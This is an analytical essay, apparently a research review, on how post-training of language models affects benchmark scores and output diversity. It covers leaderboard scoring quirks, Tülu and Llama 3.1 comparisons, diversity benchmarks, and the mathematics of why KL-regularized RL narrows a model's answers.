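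GPQA scores fell in four of the five pairs, though one of the drops was negligible. Hugging Face reported a much larger fall for Llama 3 70B, from 19.67 for the base model to 4.92 for the Instruct version. These scores correspond to about 40% and 29% correct answers, where guessing gives 25%. The Instruct version still ranked second on the leaderboard at launch, since a loss of 15 points on one test lowers the average by only 2.5.

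The maintainers wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. This is possible, but GPQA does not show it directly. The test ranks fixed options without letting the model reason in writing, and it gives no solved examples, so an aligned model that has learned to answer in full sentences may do badly because of the format. The Yi results somewhat support this explanation. MMLU-Pro also tests knowledge but includes five solved examples, and in the Yi-1.5-9B pair it rose slightly while GPQA fell by 5.9 points. In the Yi-34B pair, however, both scores fell by similar amounts, as they would if the model had lost knowledge.

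### When the scoring hides an ability

A model can score lower on MATH without being worse at mathematics, because a long answer can contain the right solution and still fail if the scoring program does not find it. This could explain why some chat models scored considerably lower on MATH than their base models when the leaderboard launched. Hugging Face noted the gap at the time and concluded that chat fine-tuning can impair mathematics, apparently by making models too verbose.

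The program did have a fault of this kind. MaziyarPanahi asked in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* why the 70B Llama-Instruct's displayed score of 31% was much higher than the one in its detailed results. The maintainers replied that, with Meta's help, they had found an error in how the program extracted answers and had recalculated every model's score. The models' texts had not changed. The maintainers did not say how much of the original gap between chat and base models was due to the error, but in the later results all three Yi-1.5 Chat models score about 10 to 12 points higher than their base models on MATH.

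Version 1 had a similar problem in its GSM8K test, which treated a colon as the end of an answer and so cut off models that wrote at length. Hugging Face found that several models, mostly from 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason but did well on the harder MATH problems in version 2.

The Tülu 3 models' BBH scores depend on the scoring method. The final 8B model has a normalised score of 16.9 on the leaderboard, roughly 41% in raw terms. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, the information page from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports 66.0% on BBH when the model is given three solved examples and can write out its reasoning before it answers. The leaderboard score largely misses the model's ability to solve these problems by reasoning in writing.

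### The scores of the Tülu models

Three of the ten models that West and Potts tested have complete sets of leaderboard scores on their pages. The 8B Tülu-Full scores are on Ai2's page. The automated account leaderboard-pr-bot posted the 70B Tülu-SFT scores, and T145 posted the 8B Tülu-DPO scores, each in a post titled *Adding Evaluation Results*. The table also includes Hermes 3, another aligned model made from the 8B Llama 3.1, whose scores are in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*.

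| Model | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-DPO, 8B | 80.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 14.7 |
| Tülu-Full, 8B | 82.6 | 16.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Hermes 3, 8B | 34.9 | 32.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 24.6 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Tülu-SFT, 70B | 80.5 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 12.6 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 30.4 |

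Rows are missing for both Llama 3.1 base models, both Llama-Instruct models, the 8B Tülu-SFT, and the 70B Tülu-DPO and Tülu-Full. These gaps make it impossible to divide the gain from the Llama 3.1 base models to Llama-Instruct among the six tests, or to recalculate it without IFEval. The Yi pairs suggest that IFEval could account for much of the gain, but they come from a different company and used different training recipes.

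Among the 8B models, IFEval alone can still decide which model ranks higher. Tülu-Full leads Hermes 3 by 5.6 points on the leaderboard but trails it by 2.8 when IFEval is left out. Tülu-Full also leads Tülu-DPO, the model from the previous training stage, but Tülu-DPO is slightly ahead on the other five tests combined.

The 0.3-point difference between these two Tülu models may be too small to mean anything. The Hugging Face results include two entries for the same version of a small Qwen model, run at different numerical precisions. Their averages are 16.5 and 17.5, and their MATH scores are 7.5 and 14.7.

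### Ten models from one family

The ten models that West and Potts compare in their figure are not independent cases. They include only two base models, and six of the eight aligned models come from the Tülu recipe. Because the models share pretraining, comparisons within each size are cleaner, but the figure provides no evidence about other model families.

Each recipe in West and Potts's study changed a model's leaderboard score, tone, knowledge of the chat format and randomness together, so the figure can't show that raising the score causes the decline in randomness. It can only show that these changes occur together in the Llama 3.1 models. Post-training could separately raise the score and reduce randomness.

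The 70B results have a smaller mismatch. West and Potts ran these models at 8-bit precision to fit them on their hardware, while the leaderboard lists models at 16-bit or 4-bit precision. A point in the figure may combine results from slightly different copies of a model, but the difference in precision is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the games.

Including the base models also guarantees part of the correlation. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, this simplifies to 1 − Σd² / 20.

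Suppose that, among the five models of one size, the base model comes last on the leaderboard and first in a game. Its rank difference of 4 adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences. The four aligned models add 4 if the leaderboard and the game put them in the same order, and 24 if the orders are reversed. So the correlation can't rise above 0, even when a higher leaderboard score goes with better play among all the aligned models. If the two orders among the aligned models are unrelated, the correlation averages −0.5. A negative correlation across all five models mostly reflects the base model's first place in the game. To learn whether the leaderboard score predicts anything beyond that, we need to look at the aligned models alone.

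### Correlations among the aligned models

The three known leaderboard averages are too few for a meaningful correlation, and among them a higher score doesn't always go with better play. The 70B Tülu-SFT scores far higher than the two 8B models and plays much better, but the 8B Tülu-Full scores slightly higher than the 8B Tülu-DPO and plays worse in both games.

Ai2 tested all eight aligned models on its own set of twelve benchmarks, and these results can serve as a substitute. Three of the benchmarks, IFEval, BBH and MATH, also appear in the leaderboard in some form. At both sizes, the order from lowest to highest average is Tülu-SFT, Llama-Instruct, Tülu-DPO and Tülu-Full, and every 70B model scores above every 8B model. This matches the leaderboard's order for the three models with known scores.

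The table gives the rank correlations between the Ai2 averages and the net game scores that West and Potts report. Ai2 did not include base models in this comparison, so the last three rows are calculated on the assumption that each base model would rank last among the models of its size. The range in the bottom row covers every possible position of the 70B base model relative to the aligned 8B models.

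| Models | Number | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, 8B | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Aligned, 70B | 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Aligned, both sizes | 8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Base and aligned, 8B | 5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Base and aligned, 70B | 5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| All | 10 | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.6 to −0.3 |

Within each size, better benchmark results go with worse play among the aligned models, but four models are very weak evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur one time in six. The correlations also depend heavily on where Llama-Instruct ranks. Ai2 chose these benchmarks while developing Tülu, so the benchmarks may favour its models. If Llama-Instruct came first at each size instead of third, the 8B hide-and-seek correlation would change from −0.8 to +0.2, and the 70B one from −0.4 to −1.0.

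Across the eight aligned models, the correlation is nearly zero, and it stays close to zero if Llama-Instruct moves to first place at each size. The correlations for all ten models are negative but modest. Even with ten independent models, a rank correlation would have to reach about −0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and these models are not independent.

In the Llama 3.1 models, post-training is associated with less unpredictable play in both games. Among post-trained models, the benchmark average is a weak predictor of how badly a model will play. These conclusions are narrower than the one the figure suggests, but they are what the comparison supports.

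### What happens as models grow

The correlation is weaker across sizes than within them because larger models tend to do better on both kinds of test. On the Ai2 benchmarks, the 70B version of each aligned model scores 11 to 12 points higher than the 8B version. The leaderboard averages of the three Yi-1.5 base models also rise with size, from 16.7 at 6 billion parameters to 22.2 at 9 billion and 25.6 at 34 billion.

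In the games, larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same type, except for Llama-Instruct. Their net scores were 0.9 to 6.6 points higher in rock-paper-scissors and 17.2 to 24.4 points higher in hide-and-seek. The larger Llama-Instruct scored 13.2 points lower than the smaller one in rock-paper-scissors and 25.0 points lower in hide-and-seek, and West and Potts don't explain why. One such recipe is not enough to tell whether Meta trained the larger model differently in some relevant way.

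Some of these gains are large compared with the losses from post-training. The 70B Tülu-SFT plays rock-paper-scissors about as well as the 8B base model, but it is still well behind that model in hide-and-seek.

The larger models drew single random numbers less evenly, so size strengthens the negative association with benchmark scores for this task, whereas it usually weakens the association for the games. However, West and Potts used the repeat counts from the ten-number sequences in their figure, not the single numbers.

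The relationship between benchmark scores and unpredictability therefore depends on the task and on what produced the better score. For most of these model types, a larger network improved both benchmark results and play. This counts against the idea that the two abilities compete directly, at least at the levels these models reached. There could still be a limit at higher levels, because even the best model was easier to exploit than a player who chooses at random.

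### Practice for the tests

A leaderboard score can also rise because a model was trained for the tests. In the simplest case, called contamination, the training data include the test questions. The maintainers found signs of contamination in version 1, and they chose GPQA for version 2 partly because its owners restrict access to the questions.

A milder and legitimate form is training on the test task, where developers use problems of the same kind as those in a test, but not the same questions. The model may learn a useful skill, but it may also learn the format of the test's questions and answers, which raises its score more than its general ability.

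The Tülu 3 recipe includes such practice openly. Ai2 says it aimed for strong performance on tasks such as MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, and the final RL stage trains on the same kinds of task. MATH and IFEval make up a third of the leaderboard average. The RL stage raised the 8B model's leaderboard scores by 2.3 points on IFEval and 0.3 on MATH, while its scores on the other four tests fell by about a quarter of a point on average. These changes are small, but they are what we would expect if the last stage mainly taught the skills it trained.

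Practice matters more in comparisons between a base model and its aligned versions. An aligned model has been trained on many thousands of instructions and questions in the format that IFEval and MATH use, while the base model has been trained only on those that occurred in its pretraining text. Part of the leaderboard gap between them therefore measures familiarity with the task. This familiarity can be useful, since users also give models instructions, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning or greater knowledge.

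The Tülu developers did not similarly aim to make models produce evenly distributed random numbers or unpredictable moves. The correlation therefore compares tests the aligned models were trained for with tests they were not trained for. Scores on the latter could decline because of what the developers chose to train, even if one model could learn to do well on both.

To separate practice from other effects, researchers could briefly fine-tune the base model on the leaderboard's task formats, without the rest of post-training, and then repeat both kinds of test. If its leaderboard score rose close to those of the aligned models while its random numbers stayed even, a higher score would not have to come with more skewed numbers. If its numbers also became skewed, even brief practice at giving single answers would be enough to narrow the distribution. None of the ten models in the figure had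 this kind of training. Tülu-SFT comes closest, but its fine-tuning covered far more than the test formats.

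## Evidence from other models and tasks

Other studies help show whether West and Potts's result holds beyond Llama 3.1. Some compare a base model with its aligned versions, while others compare small and large models of one family, or strong and weak models from different companies. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions even on the same task. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict how people's answers to a question are split. Larger models and models with better benchmark results predicted this more accurately, but instruction tuning made the predictions worse on questions that divide people.

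### Before and after post-training

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human feedback were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. The trained models' answers to the same prompt also tended to share stretches of text, which Li and colleagues interpreted as a hidden outline that keeps long answers coherent.

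Later studies looked at variety in opinions and associations, where models' answers can be compared with people's. A group's answers can vary because its members differ or because each member is inconsistent. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to separate these two causes. They drew on an experiment in which people picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", twice for each word. They had each model simulate 150 people and name two colours for each of 199 words.

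The score compares the distance between one person's two colours with the distance between different people's colours. It divides the difference by √2 and averages the results. If a person's own colours lie 10 units apart and different people's colours lie 30 units apart, the score is 14.1. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that.

In a second test, models answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the simulated population held more than one concept of each item. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models were well below both values and didn't show more disagreement over politicians than over animals.

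Models trained on preferences generally scored lower than those without such training. The average difference was 0.495 points on the colour score, which is small compared with the human value, and 0.079 on the probability of multiple concepts. One pair of Gemma models was an exception on the colour test at higher temperatures.

These results cover only part of post-training, because four of the five models without preference training were already instruction-tuned. Murthy and colleagues excluded the fifth, the Llama 2 base model, because it gave too many invalid answers. An instruction-tuned Tülu model also gave too many invalid answers on the colour test, which left three complete pairs for colours and four for concepts. In two of these pairs, the developers had tuned both models separately from the same base model, so the models differ in more than preference training.

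Noise also raises the colour score. The score averages the size of each simulated person's gap, so chance differences don't cancel out, even in a population of identical members. This may help explain why adding irrelevant or scrambled text to the prompt raised diversity more than describing a particular person did.

SimBench does include base models. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and a model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score uses total variation distance:

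score = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from the human answers / average distance of an even split from the human answers)

The average in the denominator covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split averages 0. Ten of the 45 models scored below 0.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on questions grouped by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum possible value. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at about 0.8 and became a loss above that. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.942, but the plotted points are averages over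 groups of questions, so they don't show the variation among individual questions.

Part of this pattern could arise even if the base models' predictions carried no information about people's opinions. Suppose that the average distance of an even split is 0.25, that a base model always predicts 50–50, and that its tuned version always predicts 80–20 in favour of the first option. If 90% of people choose the first option, the base model scores −60 and the tuned model 60. If people divide evenly, the base model scores 100 and the tuned model −20. Tuning then appears to help on consensus questions and hurt on divisive ones, although neither model's prediction depends on the question. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9 overall, so base models' predictions do carry some information about opinion. It is unclear how much of their advantage on divisive questions comes from that information.

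Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models do much better that way. They attribute the tuned models' worse performance on divisive questions to overly narrow predictions. The inability to sample that random-number tests reveal can't explain it, since the tuned models only had to describe the distribution. In an analysis that splits the effect of tuning into parts, narrower predictions lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while the direct effect of tuning, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46.

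Further training can reduce variation in the answers of models that already follow instructions. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models, nearly all of them instruction-tuned, on answers from the World Values Survey. The models played people from 14 countries and answered 31 survey questions. One score measures how closely a model's answers match those of the real respondents it plays. The other, shown in the table, measures how much its answers differ from country to country. Human respondents scored 37.9 on the second measure.

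| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all 14 countries | Fine-tuned without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

In every model, fine-tuning improved the match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points and reduced the differences between countries.

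Zhang and colleagues generated all answers at temperature 0, so the diversity score measures only whether a model's most probable answer changes with the person it plays. On a question about attendance at religious services, 39% of human respondents chose the most common option. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the human distribution for every person it played would still choose that option every time and score as having no diversity.

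But temperature 0 can't explain the whole effect. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat". Even at temperature 0, a model with accurate probabilities would usually have given the more popular answer.

Zhang and colleagues also correlated the two scores across models. Before fine-tuning, the models that matched people better were less diverse, with a correlation of −0.909. After fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.614 for the models trained on all countries and −0.536 for the others, neither statistically significant. They conclude that the trade-off arises during tuning and is not a consistent relation between models.

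The first half of that conclusion has good support, since all six models changed in the same direction. The second half has weaker support. With six models, a correlation has to reach about −0.81 to be significant, so a nonsignificant −0.614 could easily reflect a real relation. Pooling the models before and after training on all countries gives −0.957, but this mostly reflects the gap between the two groups, just as the base models' position produces much of the correlation in West and Potts's figure.

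### Small and large models of one family

If models with higher benchmark scores give more repetitive answers, larger models, which usually score higher, should repeat themselves more. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 aligned models 1,100 requests that each have many good answers. They wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every request ten times at temperature 1.

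The researchers then sorted the ten answers into classes. Two answers belong to different classes if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names stays in the same class. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to apply this rule. A program compares each new answer with one random member of every existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and starts a new class if none does. On the remaining 100 pairs, the model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than large differences between models.

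| Family | Average number of distinct answers out of ten, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 5.66 (2B), 3.25 (9B), 3.03 (27B) |
| Llama 3 | 6.74 (1B), 5.10 (3B), 5.24 (8B), 2.49 (70B), 3.20 (405B) |
| Command R | 3.58 (R7B), 2.68 (R), 2.79 (R+) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2.83 (Flash-Lite), 2.81 (Flash), 2.25 (Pro) |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.94 (Haiku), 1.76 (Sonnet) |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 (mini), 2.88 (full) |

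In five of the six families, the largest model gave fewer distinct answers than the smallest, although the decline isn't steady and some differences are tiny. The Llama row mixes releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, whose post-training may differ. The count still falls within a single release, from 5.24 at 8B to 3.20 at 405B for Llama 3.1 and from 6.74 at 1B to 5.10 at 3B for Llama 3.2.

Some of the variety in the smallest models' answers is of little use. The 1B Llama gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but it scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that also accounts for the quality of each new answer, compared with 3.76 for the 8B Llama. Poor answers don't explain all of the small models' variety, because the 2B Gemma had the highest combined score of any model, at 4.63.

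On SimBench, size has the opposite effect. Larger models predicted human answers better, with or without instruction tuning. Size also changed the effect of tuning. Among the OLMo-2 models, the base versions did better than the tuned ones at 7B and 13B, and the tuned 7B model scored −21.4. At 32B, a tuned version scored 19.8 and the base model scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Whether tuning appears to help or harm this ability can therefore depend on which model sizes are tested. Murthy and colleagues tested only 7B models, and Ansari tested none above 8B.

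NoveltyBench counts an answer as distinct if it differs usefully from the earlier ones, regardless of how often each answer appears. SimBench scores how closely the proportions of a model's answers match those of people's answers, and a larger model may have learned more about how people answer. But larger models don't match proportions better on every task. Single random numbers also have to follow set proportions, and West and Potts's larger models produced them less evenly.

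NoveltyBench includes no base models, so it can't separate the effect of a larger network from that of more intensive post-training. It does provide evidence on whether models can still produce the answers they usually leave out. On the 100 handwritten requests, the researchers compared Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro with eight members of their own team, who each wrote one answer per request. When the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in its context and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people. Rewording the request, or telling the model to give unique answers, increased variety only a little.

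These models could therefore still produce the alternatives, but they rarely did so when each request started afresh. Asked five times for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while the eight people named eight different cars. A user can get other suggestions by asking for more, but users who ask only once will mostly get the same car. NoveltyBench notes, however, that a consistent recommendation may be what users want.

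### Strong and weak models from different companies

Unlike West and Potts, Hu and colleagues found that eight models' SimBench scores correlated positively with their scores on five other tests. The correlation was 0.94 for MMLU-Pro, 0.86 for a set of GPQA questions and 0.79 for IFEval, all of them leaderboard tests. It was 0.71 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and 0.48 for a test of competition mathematics.

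Eight models are enough to show that the correlation with MMLU-Pro is positive, but too few to estimate its strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99. For the mathematics test, the interval is about −0.34 to 0.88, so the ranking of the five tests could be due to chance.

This positive correlation is compatible with the harm that tuning does on divisive questions. A strong model may start with so much more knowledge of people that it still predicts better than a weaker one after tuning has narrowed its answers. The correlation also uses overall scores, so it doesn't show whether stronger models do better on divisive questions.

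Results on creative tasks are mixed. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models on eight tasks in creative writing, logical reasoning and divergent thinking (finding many different or unusual ideas). In one divergent-thinking task, the model lists ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and in another it lists unusual uses for an everyday object such as a bottle. The reasoning tasks also require originality. For example, the model has to solve a programming problem without certain common techniques.

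Hou and colleagues compared models small enough to run on local hardware with models that researchers can in practice use only through a company's servers, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and the large DeepSeek models. The server-based models scored 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 in writing and reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with scores for other kinds of creativity.

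The stronger models did no worse at divergent thinking, so this result doesn't show a trade-off. It suggests that whatever improved their writing and reasoning didn't carry over to it. Hou and colleagues point out that post-training has focused much less on divergent thinking, which fits the idea that models improve most on the skills their developers train. Some of the tasks also ask for several ideas in one answer, so a model can avoid repeating itself within a list and still give nearly the same list next time, as with West and Potts's lists of ten numbers.

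### Similar answers from different models

If each model repeated itself but different models gave different answers, users could still find variety by asking several models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models do give different answers. They extracted about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from real conversations to create a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. The main results cover 25 models.

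Answers were compared using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81 and shared some phrases word for word.

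These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.8 comes simply from answering the same request.

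Some excess similarity remained after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified such pairs. Jiang and colleagues had reported a share two to three times as high, 61.2%, for all pairs of answers to the same request, even though they used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Across twelve requests for metaphors, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the earlier result. When asked to "Write a metaphor about time", the newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, while 43 of the older study's open models did so in 90.2% of 2,150 answers. The newer models are still repetitive on this topic, but their lower share doesn't show that models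 have improved, because the groups of models and the exact wording of the request differ. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics.

The format of an answer can change the measured variety. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from five models. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised the variety as an effective number of metaphors, the exponential of the entropy, which equals n when n metaphors are equally common. This number was 6.23 for all answers but 1.86 for those that gave a single metaphor.

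Neither study has a reliable human comparison. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why closed models can't settle the question

Claude, GPT and Gemini models have no public base versions, so outside researchers can see how repetitive the models' answers are but can't compare them with answers from before post-training. The river metaphor could be common because it is common in the pretraining text, because post-training made it more common, or because the developers trained on text from other language models. Any of these would produce the same answers, so Jiang and colleagues leave open the cause of the similarity between models.

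Comparing successive releases of a closed model doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, since the company may have changed the pretraining data, network size and post-training at the same time. Using another company's base model adds a difference in pretraining data. Comparisons of size are also less exact, because the company doesn't publish parameter counts. Haiku is smaller than Sonnet, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much, or whether the two had the same post-training.

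When a model's base and intermediate versions are public, a researcher can extend the test by having the base model complete a text that calls for a metaphor about time, then counting how many completions compare time to a river. If rivers make up 80% of the answers there too, post-training didn't create the pattern. If they make up 30%, the researcher can compare the successive post-trained versions to find the stage at which the share rose.

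## How post-training narrows a model's answers

Each stage of post-training adjusts a model's probabilities to optimize an objective function. By working out which probabilities are optimal, we can tell whether a stage would narrow the model's answers even if training worked perfectly.

### Learning from examples

SFT uses maximum likelihood, which means it seeks the model that gives the example answers the highest probability. Suppose 100 examples answer a request for a metaphor about time, with 80 comparing time to a river and 20 to a thief. If the model picks the river with probability q and the thief otherwise, the log probability of the examples is 80 ln q + 20 ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals −50.0. It falls to −64.0 at q = 0.95 and to minus infinity at q = 1, where the model never picks the thief.

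The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this tendency mode covering, because the model has to spread its probability over all the main kinds of answer in the examples. The model should therefore become narrow only if the examples are narrow.

Post-training examples are often narrow because many come from a few "teacher" models that are already aligned. If a teacher picks the river in 90% of its answers, a model trained on that teacher alone should do the same, even if its base model picked the river only 30% of the time. Adding an equal number of answers from a second teacher that picks the river 30% of the time would lower the share to 60%. Consistent with this, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 fine-tuned on two teachers' answers lost more variety during fine-tuning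 than one trained on a broader mix.

Many datasets also contain only one answer per prompt. A model fits each such prompt best by giving that answer a probability of 100%, so it learns variety only by treating similar prompts alike. How well this works seems to vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model can end up less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that SFT has no built-in bias in either direction.

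### Learning from rewards

RL has no set of answers to copy. It raises the average reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

score = average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of new × ln(new / old), where "new" and "old" are an answer's probabilities after and before training. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities with the highest possible score are

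new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution G. Substituting it into the first formula turns the score into β ln Z − β × KL(new, G). Training can't change Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the score is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the new distribution is G.

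Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. The ratio between the two probabilities is the old ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). Because the difference is exponentiated, a small advantage in reward can become a large advantage in probability. The table shows the final probability of the better answer for a model with only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

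| β | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last row is realistic. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10^43 times as probable as the other if the two start out equally probable. A score difference of 0.1 may be just an error in the reward model, so training could remove an answer that people would have liked just as much.

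The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only reward divided by β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. DPO starts from the same formula but infers the rewards from pairs of answers, so in theory it has the same tendency.

If the better answer starts with a probability of 10%, it ends up as probable as the answer that was initially more probable when β is about 0.046. It becomes the more probable of the two only if β is lower than that. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, one with a higher reward and the other more probable at the start. According to the formula, the switch should happen at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

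In an early experiment, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that models trained by RL on human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only with SFT, but gave less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues note that variety fell both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. The formula above directly explains only the loss among answers to the same prompt, because it treats each prompt separately. Answers to different prompts could become more alike if the reward favours the same style for every prompt.

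### When several answers are equally good

An automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward. The difference in reward between two correct answers is therefore zero, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If A and B earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives A almost exactly 90% of the time and B 10%. It now succeeds on nearly every attempt instead of half of them, but A is still nine times as common as B, and weakening the penalty further would not change that ratio.

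GX-Chen and colleagues use these results to argue that the usual RL objective produces a narrow range of answers by design. They count a distribution as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. When rewards differ and β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward. When rewards are equal but the starting model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others, the trained model does too. In both cases, even a perfect training algorithm with unlimited data would produce a narrow model.

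The argument describes the best possible solution, but real training may stop well short of it. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent that solution, and the formula requires a penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the RL stage of Olmo 3 uses none. With β at zero, any mixture of the top-scoring answers is equally good, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on where it started and how the algorithm moves it.

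Training removes variety when answers earn different rewards, but when rewards are equal, the optimum leaves the base model's variety unchanged. If every integer from 0 to 10 earned the same reward, a base model with a nearly even spread would keep it, so equal rewards can't explain why West and Potts's aligned models gave so many sevens.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment shows that training can narrow a model's answers more than the theory predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The theoretical optimum keeps the starting ratio between the two numbers, so it would lead to a single number only if that ratio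 was already extreme, and it doesn't explain why some runs would settle on the less probable number.

The path of training offers a likely explanation. Take the simplest case, a model with one adjustable logit for each answer. An average training step without a penalty changes each logit in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

In the example with answers A and B, the average reward is 0.5 at the start. A's logit rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and B's by only 0.025, because the model produces B less often and so has fewer chances to learn from it. This one step raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 9 to 11, even though the two answers earn the same reward. The penalty pulls the ratio back towards 9, but only weakly if β is small. Chance adds to the effect, since each step uses a limited number of samples, and an answer that happens to come up more often gets more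 reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes.

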